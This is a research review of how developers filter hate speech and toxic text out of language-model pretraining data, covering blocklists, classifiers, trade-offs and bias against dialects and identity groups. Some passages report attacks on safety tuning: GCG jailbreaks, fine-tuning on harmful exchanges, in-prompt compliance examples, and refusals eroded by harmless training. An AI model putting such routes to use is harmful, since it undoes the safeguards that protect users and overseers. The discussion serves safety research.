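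The quality filters remove far more sentences than the other filters, but they don't select for hate speech. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the text, the Reddit-based one by about a quarter, so a developer cannot rely on a quality filter to remove harmful text as well.

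### Recent recipes

Researchers at Google and DeepMind have filtered corpora by scoring the text with Perspective and removing what it flagged. Hartmann and colleagues report a related pipeline at Cohere. Open projects usually use their own filters.

Some pipelines rely heavily on blocklists. *From Data to Device* used UT1 as well as its limit on profane words. *FLUX* (2026), a recipe for preparing web data, also starts with UT1, which removed 0.26% of the text. Three more filters check page addresses for bad words, and the most lenient rejects a page only if its address contains two. Together they removed another 0.08%. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used an expanded blocklist against spam and adult content, then removed pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive. Together, these steps cut the collection by 84.6%, so most of what a pipeline discards has nothing to do with hate.

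The Apertus classifiers use XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of the BERT type, to turn each document into a list of numbers, from which a small network for each language computes a toxicity score. The Apertus team took most of its training examples from ToxicCommons, a dataset that Arnett and colleagues built from digitised books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. A language model had rated each text from 0 to 3 for each of five kinds of harm: racial, gender-based, religious and disability-based discrimination, and violence. The team counted any text with a total above 0 as toxic.

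This choice likely has two side effects. The classifiers were trained on old print but applied to modern web pages. Their training data also included many texts that were merely violent, because the model that rated ToxicCommons flagged almost any description of a violent event. A news report about a war may therefore get a higher toxicity score than a politely worded attack on a minority.

The Apertus filter also covers less of the data than the 5% figure suggests. The team exempted code, mathematics and two educational collections because it considered them already filtered. In the first, fourth and fifth of the five training stages, all the general English web text came from those two collections. Selecting for educational value may well remove most hate speech, but the quality filters above performed poorly, which is a reason to check.

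### Keeping toxic text in another form

Common Corpus is a collection of about two trillion tokens of openly licensed and public domain text, made by the French company PleIAs. The company needed to keep most of it, and found that detectors built for web text misjudged old documents. One detector tended to give higher scores to text that had many capital letters or contained words such as "fear" and "army". In one set of historical newspapers, a word on the usual blocklists always referred to a female dog.

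Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe the filter they used instead for the public domain texts. It relies on Celadon, a classifier trained on ToxicCommons that gives a text a score from 0 to 3 for each of the five harms. In the pipeline that Arnett and colleagues set out, the total decides what happens:

- With a total of 0 to 3, and no single score of 3, the text stays as it is.
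- With a total of 4 to 6, or one score of 3 and nothing else, a language model writes a content warning to go with the text.
- With a total of 7 or more, the language model rewrites the text to remove the toxicity while keeping its style.

A text can contain mild bias in three categories and still pass the filter unchanged. The team preferred this to overcorrecting, because sanitizing a collection of historical documents removes much of its value. The labels are the weak point, because Celadon learned from a language model's ratings, and people annotated only 15 passages to check that model before it rated the other two million.

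According to Arnett and colleagues, Google used a fixed version of Perspective to add control tokens to part of the training data for PaLM 2, its 2023 language model. These tokens are special markers that indicate how toxic each text is, without changing its wording. During training, the model learns what kind of writing goes with each marker. The developer can later supply the low-toxicity marker to steer the model towards civil text.

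The model still trains on the toxic documents, so it may learn what hate speech looks like. A false positive also does less damage, because the mislabeled page stays in the data. But the model also learns the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective scores a dialect as toxic, the low-toxicity marker will steer the model away from that dialect.

Meta did not filter Llama 2's pretraining data for toxicity. Touvron, Martin and colleagues gave three reasons in *Llama 2* (2023). The first is that a model trained on unfiltered text is more widely useful, for instance for classifying hate speech. The second is that heavy filtering can accidentally erase demographic groups from the data. The third is that the chat version could learn safe behaviour from fewer examples in later training. Experiments can test the first and third reasons, which are predictions about the finished model.

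Meta measured the hate speech it had left in its data by scoring each line in a sample of English documents and averaging the scores for each document. About 0.2% of the documents averaged 0.5 or higher. The share containing some hate speech was probably higher, because a few hateful lines barely raise a long document's average. For Llama 3, Meta instead removed pages from blocklisted sites.

### What developers disclose

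Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, which they found mainly through leaderboards. They sorted the ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight strategies. Some models appear under more than one strategy.

| Strategy | How it works | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, DeBERTa, ERNIE 3.0, LinkBERT, Vega v2 |
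| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | GPT-3, DSIR, Mamba, MPT-7B, MAmmoTH2 |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that differ too much from good examples | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM, Mamba, MAmmoTH2 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier flags | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo (Dolma), Yi-Lightning |
| Rule-based | Drop text that matches a word list or another rule | T5 (C4), Falcon, Gemma |
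| URL blocklist | Drop pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or label examples | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5, INCITE (RedPajama), Llama 3 |

The first three strategies select text by source or quality, and any effect on hate speech is incidental. The table undercounts blocklist use because it lists Llama 3 only under its developer's safety policy.

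The survey found no mention of a strategy for another ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Their developers may still have filtered the data, but outsiders don't know what these models were not trained on, so they cannot tell whether a gap in a model's knowledge comes from a filter.

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's account, developers became more open about filtering, then less so. The makers of early models such as BERT did not treat harmful training text as a problem. After a critical paper by Bender and colleagues in 2021, developers began to publish their filters, and C4 is available both filtered and unfiltered. More recent reports follow standard documentation templates but fill them with generalities. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" without naming them. Apertus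 is an exception, since its developers released both their classifiers and their pipeline code.

### Why small classifiers do the work

Guard models and other large language models can apply a more careful definition than a small classifier, but they are too slow for most pretraining collections. Celadon, a small classifier, scored 100,000 texts in 5 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. Arnett and colleagues needed 3.4 hours to label the same number with Llama 3.1.

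The Olmo 3 web collection had 9.7 billion documents after Ai2 removed duplicates. If each counted as one text, Celadon would need about 8,100 processor-hours to score them all, and Llama 3.1 would need about 333,000. Llama's total is 14 times the 23,040 processor-hours PleIAs used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" would be faster than Llama, which had to rate five kinds of harm, but still much slower than Celadon.

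A free hosted service would not have solved the problem either. Splitting the same collection into 500-character pieces for Perspective gives 73 billion requests. Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day for all its users in 2021, and at that rate the collection would take nearly five months to process.

Developers further reduce computation by running the least demanding filters first and by using smaller classifiers. Ai2 applied its topic and quality classifiers only after simpler rules and deduplication had reduced 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. IBM's compact English detector has four layers instead of the usual twelve. It processed a set of book files 3.4 times as fast as IBM's BERT-sized detector and, on an ordinary processor, scored single inputs nearly seven times as fast.

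As a compromise, a small classifier can scan every document and a large model can check the ones it flags, which is how PleIAs uses Celadon. If Celadon flagged 5% of the Olmo 3 documents, the two steps together would take about 25,000 hours instead of 333,000. The large model could keep harmless pages that Celadon had flagged by mistake, but it would not check the hateful ones that Celadon had missed.

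Alternatively, a large model can label a sample and a small one can learn from the labels. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-4o label three million web pages and used 253,000 of them to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. On their category of hate and violence, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44, measured against GPT-4o's labels. For sexual content, the figures were 0.92 and 0.88, so a small model apparently learns to recognize pornography much more easily than hate.

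### What filters leave behind

The same three million pages show what remained in popular collections after filtering. One million came from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a large collection that its makers filtered partly by site address. GPT-4o's instructions distinguished toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical ones, which discuss it neutrally, as a news report or a history of riots would.

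| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Toxic: all five categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The filtered collections have much less sexual content than raw Common Crawl but at least as large a share of hate and violence. This is consistent with the filters used, since C4's word list and the usual site blocklists mainly catch pornography. Hateful pages can become a larger share even as their number falls, because the pipelines also remove many shopping pages, so news and opinion make up more of what is left.

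The figures for hate are rough. On a test set with 43 toxic pages in this category, GPT-4o's labels had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61, mostly because it often mislabelled pages that report someone else's hateful words. These labels are too inaccurate to reliably distinguish 0.2% from 0.3%. Even so, at 0.3%, a collection of a billion pages would contain three million that promote hate or violence.

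*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that every pretraining dataset come with a safety report card. The card would show how a sample of the data scores for safety and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. The phrase count ignores context, as a word list does.

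## What filtering does to the trained model

Researchers test whether filtering makes a model produce less hateful text by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing their output. Each comparison requires at least two full training runs, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than those behind current chatbots, with one to two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

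### Less toxic output, at a price

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two collections, C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. They then sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with Perspective, counting scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. The table shows the results for C4, which they used without its word filter. The last three columns give the change relative to the model trained on all the documents.

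| Perspective threshold | Data kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic output, all prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 41.8% | | | |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
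| 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Toxic output fell by half only at the strictest threshold, which removed 39% of the data. On the Pile, removing 40% of the data lowered toxic output by 31%.

The team measured recognition by training each model further on labelled examples of toxicity and hate speech, so that column shows how good a detector each model could become. The drop at the strictest threshold comes mainly from DynaHate, a deliberately difficult hate speech dataset. Scores barely changed on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. A developer who plans to turn the model into a guard model therefore has a reason to filter lightly.

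Longpre and colleagues suggest that question answering may have suffered simply because the models had less text to learn from. A small experiment in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this. Removing the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from the training text of very small models reduced their bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. The amount of text is probably not the whole explanation, though. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7% and toxic output rose by 15.6%.

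DeepMind researchers had filtered much more heavily two years earlier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 with Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Without the Perspective filtering, 44% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. With it, the share fell to 28%, 20% and 17%. Screening the output reduced the share further, to 5%, when the team sampled up to four continuations from the unfiltered model and used a separate BERT detector to pick a harmless one.

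Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the toxicity of 300 continuations from each model. The average human rating fell along with Perspective's, so filtering did make the models less toxic. But once the team had applied strong measures, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as likely toxic were false positives. This was partly because toxic text had become rarer and partly because of identity terms. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". The team therefore doubted that lowering the automatic score further would make the output less toxic to readers.

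The most heavily filtered model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. It scored 34.9% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 50.1% for the unfiltered model. But people who read the models' continuations saw little difference in grammar, clarity or relevance.

### Checking the result with a second detector

Welbl and colleagues could compare Perspective's scores with human judgments. Most researchers have only automatic scores, often from the same detector that filtered the training data. The model learns from any hateful text the detector missed, and the detector then misses the same kind of text in the model's output.

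In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, an open model design with one billion parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. For one version, they replaced documents that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean text, keeping the amount of data the same. They chose Detoxify because they also used it to grade the trained models, which gave filtering its best chance of success. The table shows the highest score among 25 completions of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The second detector is a version of RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen to recognise implicit toxicity. DPO (direct preference optimisation) tunes a finished model on pairs of better and worse replies.

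| | Graded by Detoxify | Graded by the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Toxicity filter | 0.375 (−36%) | 0.404 (−26%) |
| DPO without filtering | 0.437 (−25%) | 0.401 (−27%) |

Filtering clearly beats DPO when Detoxify is the grader, but the two are level with the other detector, so a developer who saw only the Detoxify results would overrate filtering. The detectors are sensitive to somewhat different things, and some of the difference between the two results may arise because the filter handles open insults better than veiled ones.

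Coalson and colleagues mainly tested a different method. They estimated which training tokens did most to make toxic completions likely, then penalised the model for predicting those tokens. This lowered the score to 0.118 on Detoxify and 0.245 on the second detector, using at most 2% of the tokens. But the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, which had not happened with the toxicity filter.

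### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers usually tune a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave well before they release it. A filter that improves the raw model could make this tuning harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text instead of removing it.

Researchers trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4, which they treated as clean, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The largest mixture had 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

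Raising the share of 4chan text in the training data, up to 20%, made the untuned models more toxic but also better at judging whether ToxiGen statements were toxic. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing would give 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%.

The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was a written instruction to be respectful, and another was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. To steer the model, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of its 384 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) to tell toxic from harmless text. They then shifted the activity of the 30 heads with the best probes away from the toxic side. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and direct preference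 optimization (DPO).

The table compares the model trained without 4chan text and the model trained with 10%. Toxicity is Perspective's rating of the output, from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| | ToxiGen prompts: 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: 0% / 10% | Loss: 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
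| Written instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before any intervention, but less toxic after every intervention. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan text.

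Some of the advantage disappears when the models are compared at similar loss. The 4chan model has a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model has a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO row is better evidence for most developers because DPO is a common way to tune assistants, and the gain is large on both sets of prompts with nearly the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning shows only a small gain.

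Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for prompts that get a model to produce harmful content. Without steering, the attack worked about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

### Why exposure might help

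The proposed explanation is that a model needs to see enough toxic text to form a distinct concept of it. Inside a model, a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of its activity. Models represent more concepts than that space has dimensions, so directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

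Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length one. Entanglement ranges from 0, where steering along one direction does not affect any other concept, to 1, where it shifts some other concept as much as the intended one. In a toy model that represented twelve sequences in four dimensions, a sequence that was rare in training had higher entanglement than the others, and the gap closed as the team added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a real model's training data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and steering away from toxicity would then damage those concepts too.

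The evidence from the Olmo models is weaker than the toy result. Probes separated toxic from harmless text about one percentage point more accurately on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best ones. These results suggest that the concept became easier to find, but they don't establish that it overlapped less with other concepts. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28. Less overlap should produce the opposite pattern, unless the same steering setting pushes one model harder than the other.

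The best share of toxic data could also be quite different for a large model, since these models were small and trained on little text. Adding 4chan data differs from leaving a web collection unfiltered, because hateful pages are well under 1% of the collections that Mendu and colleagues examined. 4chan posts are also informal conversation as well as abuse, and Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on polite forum posts, which would show whether the toxicity itself made the difference. Finally, Perspective did all the scoring, and a model trained on a lot of 4chan text might have learned coded hate that Perspective misses. Only human raters could rule that out.

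### Filtering compared with rewriting and safety examples

*Safety Pretraining* starts from a similar doubt about filtering but does not recommend training on raw toxic text. It trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and used classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5, covering discrimination and harassment along with fraud, hacking and other dangers. After pretraining, each model was tuned to refuse harmful requests, then trained further on school maths problems. Harmless training like this often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

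| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

The rewriting kept the facts and added context. One page was little more than a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. A language model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and how racism led to it.

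The team also inserted a warning marker throughout harmful passages. As the trained model generated text, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the marker. Together with the other measures, this lowered the success rate to 8.4%. When the team introduced the marker during later tuning instead of pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the result most relevant to filtering, but it is easy to read too much into it. Keeping only pages with a score of 0 also removes much history and news, so it is much stricter than a hate speech filter. The test measures compliance with many kinds of harmful requests, not how often the model writes hateful text unprompted. The improvement from the added texts is larger and more convincing, though it is unsurprising for refusals, which closely resemble the responses that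 score well on the test.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied a different subject, similarly reports that adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well improved a model's conduct more than removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly. The evidence on rewriting is mixed. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that rewrites toxic training text and substantially lowers the toxicity of the resulting model. In the BabyLM experiment, however, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, while deleting them reduced it significantly. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model passed on its own biases.

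### Knowledge and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering in another area. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the missing material during further training of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

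O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not tendencies. Knowledge of a laboratory method is precise and comes from a few documents, so a model trained without them cannot easily infer it. Insults don't require such knowledge. A model trained without hateful posts still learns the words "immigrants" and "vermin", and a user can get it to combine them.

To test the idea, they attacked two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Further training on 3,900 harmful exchanges broke the filtered model's refusals almost as easily as the unfiltered model's. When they put examples of compliance into the prompt, the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they come from a single pair of small models, and the requests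 were for harmful help in general, not hate speech in particular. Part of hate speech is also more like knowledge, such as coded terms and conspiracy theories, and filtering might remove that part even if it can't remove the tendency. Nobody appears to have tested this.

More recent work has focused on filtering out knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in size. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model on medical text. The filtered models could still learn to behave as intended on medical questions, so later tuning does not always require exposure to the subject during pretraining. Whether the effects of toxicity filtering also change with scale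 remains an open question. One likely reason is that experiments on pretraining data are expensive, slow and prone to error (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

### Base models, assistants and open weights

Filtering is worthwhile for a base model that people will use without further tuning. Every direct comparison found that it made output less toxic, and human raters agreed in Welbl and colleagues' study. A moderate threshold avoids most of the loss in performance. At a threshold of 0.7, Longpre and colleagues removed 14% of C4, and toxic output fell by 24% while question-answering performance fell by about 1%. Replacing the deleted pages with other clean text, as Coalson and colleagues did, should reduce the loss further, but this may become harder for the largest developers, who are running short of new text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*,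 Mohri and Duchi (2026) studied quality filters under such a shortage and found that, given enough computing power, no filter did better than training on all the text.

The case for filtering is much weaker for a tuned assistant. In *Safety Pretraining*, the standard model and the full safety-pretrained model both complied with almost no harmful requests immediately after safety tuning, so the pretraining data made little visible difference on that measure. Li and colleagues' DPO results even suggest that some exposure to toxic text helps. Those results don't justify adding 4chan data to a commercial model, but they are a reason not to filter aggressively on the assumption that the assistant will benefit. Developers often combine moderate filtering with moderate safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, then training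 a separate model for safety and merging its behaviour with that of a more capable one.

A developer can test a filtering choice on small models first, if each version gets the same tuning as the final assistant. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 processors. If they had compared only the untuned models, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about toxic data.

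When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can leave out the steering or train the model further. The 4chan model would then be a poor choice, because it was the more toxic of the two without any intervention. Users who train an open model for a harmless purpose may also weaken its safety tuning by accident, as happened with training on maths problems. The rewritten texts, refusals and warning markers protected against this far better than filtering alone.

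None of these methods will stop someone who wants a hateful model and has hateful text to train it on. Even for specialised knowledge, where filtering works best, its protection may be weaker than it looked in 2025. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model trained without medical text needed only 100,000 tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rearranges the weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its output, and finds that it then takes longer to learn the dangerous material than the filtered model does. Some of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the filtered model's weights are arranged rather than from the removal of text from its training data.

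## Whose text is wrongly removed or blocked

Meta left Llama 2's pretraining data unfiltered partly because filters can erase demographic groups from the data. This can happen when a detector treats an identity word or a dialect as a sign of hate. The harmless text it removes is often by or about the people hate speech targets.

### How identity words and dialects come to look hateful

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. For "black", which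 appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, the share was about 11%, close to the average. A classifier trained on this data makes fewer mistakes if it gives comments containing "gay" a higher score, and the data has too few harmless examples to correct this.

Annotators can also cause harmless posts to be flagged, because they often don't know who wrote a post or to whom, and many are unfamiliar with African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. They also trained a classifier on a widely used collection of 25,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly labelled 46.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets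 in white-aligned English (the variety they associated with white Americans).

The same collection had a separate label for hate speech, for which the bias was reversed. The classifier wrongly applied that label to 0.8% of the tweets in African American English and 3.8% of those in white-aligned English. With a second collection, the figures were 1.7% and 0.8%. The large dialect bias in these experiments was therefore in judgments of offensiveness, so a developer who uses a toxicity score as a proxy for hate speech introduces a bias that a dedicated hate speech label might have avoided.

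A word list can make these mistakes without any training data. C4's list began as a way to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex", which often appears in medical and legal writing, and slurs that some of the people they target have reclaimed.

The effect on people depends on how the detector's scores are used. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a website that deletes every high-scoring comment, which makes it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with that word may appear sooner than others.

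### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% were mainly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be missing than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

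The team also estimated the dialect of each document. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

These dialect figures are less reliable than they appear. The program that assigned the dialects was trained on tweets, and Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers to check its labels in C4. The speakers found features of African American English in 45% of the texts that the program gave a 50–60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it gave a probability of 90% or more. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore partly reflects the list's effect on music pages. But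 the direction of the result is probably right, because a separate program that detects grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he at home", found every feature less often after filtering.

Trained filters can have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in both dialects, and scaled the scores so that a lower score meant a filter was more likely to remove the text. Thirteen of the filters, including Dolma's toxicity classifier, gave African American English lower average scores. They compared scores rather than removal decisions, so the result does not show how much text each filter would delete at its usual threshold.

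### Mentions of named people

In comparing seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier also examined whom the removed text was about. They looked up named people in Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, and sorted them by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" origin category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The percentages are the share of mentions that each filter removed, averaged over five samples.

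| | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 22,185 | 85,276 | 5,292 | 15,272 |
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
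| Wikipedia-based quality filter | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Reddit-based quality filter | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

All five filters aimed at harm removed at least as large a share of women's mentions as of men's from the same background, but some of the gaps were tiny. Perspective's gap between Western women and Western men was about four mentions out of 22,185. Profanity-check removed Western women's mentions four times as often as Western men's, but it still removed fewer than one in a hundred of the women's.

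C4's word list has the widest gap of the five, but it lowers women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The Reddit-based quality filter raises that share to 24.7%, because it removes so many mentions of men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, so part of the gap comes from filters removing pornography, as intended.

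This method counts only people with a Wikidata entry, so it misses sentences about "a gay man" or "Mexican women" that name nobody. Identity words should matter most in those sentences.

### What detoxified models lose

If a detector is biased against a dialect, adjusting a language model with the same kind of data may make the model worse at that dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. All four of their methods relied on comments that people had labelled for toxicity. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words, and one generated ten replies and kept the least toxic.

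The team measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One steering method raised it by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With the other method, the gap between dialects grew as the steering got stronger. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting shown.

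Such extreme settings would make a model useless for many purposes, so the human ratings are more informative. Crowdworkers compared the four methods' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. For all four methods, the continuations drifted off topic more often when the tweet was in African American English.

None of the four methods is a pretraining filter, though further training on harmless comments comes close. The study is therefore indirect evidence about filtering, and its model is far weaker than current ones. It does suggest a harm that toxicity scores cannot detect, because a model can misunderstand a speaker and still reply politely.

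### The 2026 audit of filters and guard models

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited filters and guard models, covering both identity words and named people. The researchers took sentences mentioning gender or regional origin from about 103,000 Common Crawl documents. They tested four filters: C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a BERT model trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. They also tested three guard models of about eight billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with an academic safety benchmark.

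The systems often disagreed. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. C4's word list agreed with those two better than Llama Guard did, at about 0.50. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model.

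Stranisci and colleagues found that guard decisions are strongly associated with the words on blocklists, but this doesn't show that the guard models react to single words. C4's list mostly matches sexual terms, and even a guard model that understood every sentence perfectly would flag much of the pornography that contains those terms.

The next table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged, depending on whom the sentence mentioned. For Qwen3Guard, the team counted the label "controversial" as a flag.

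| | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
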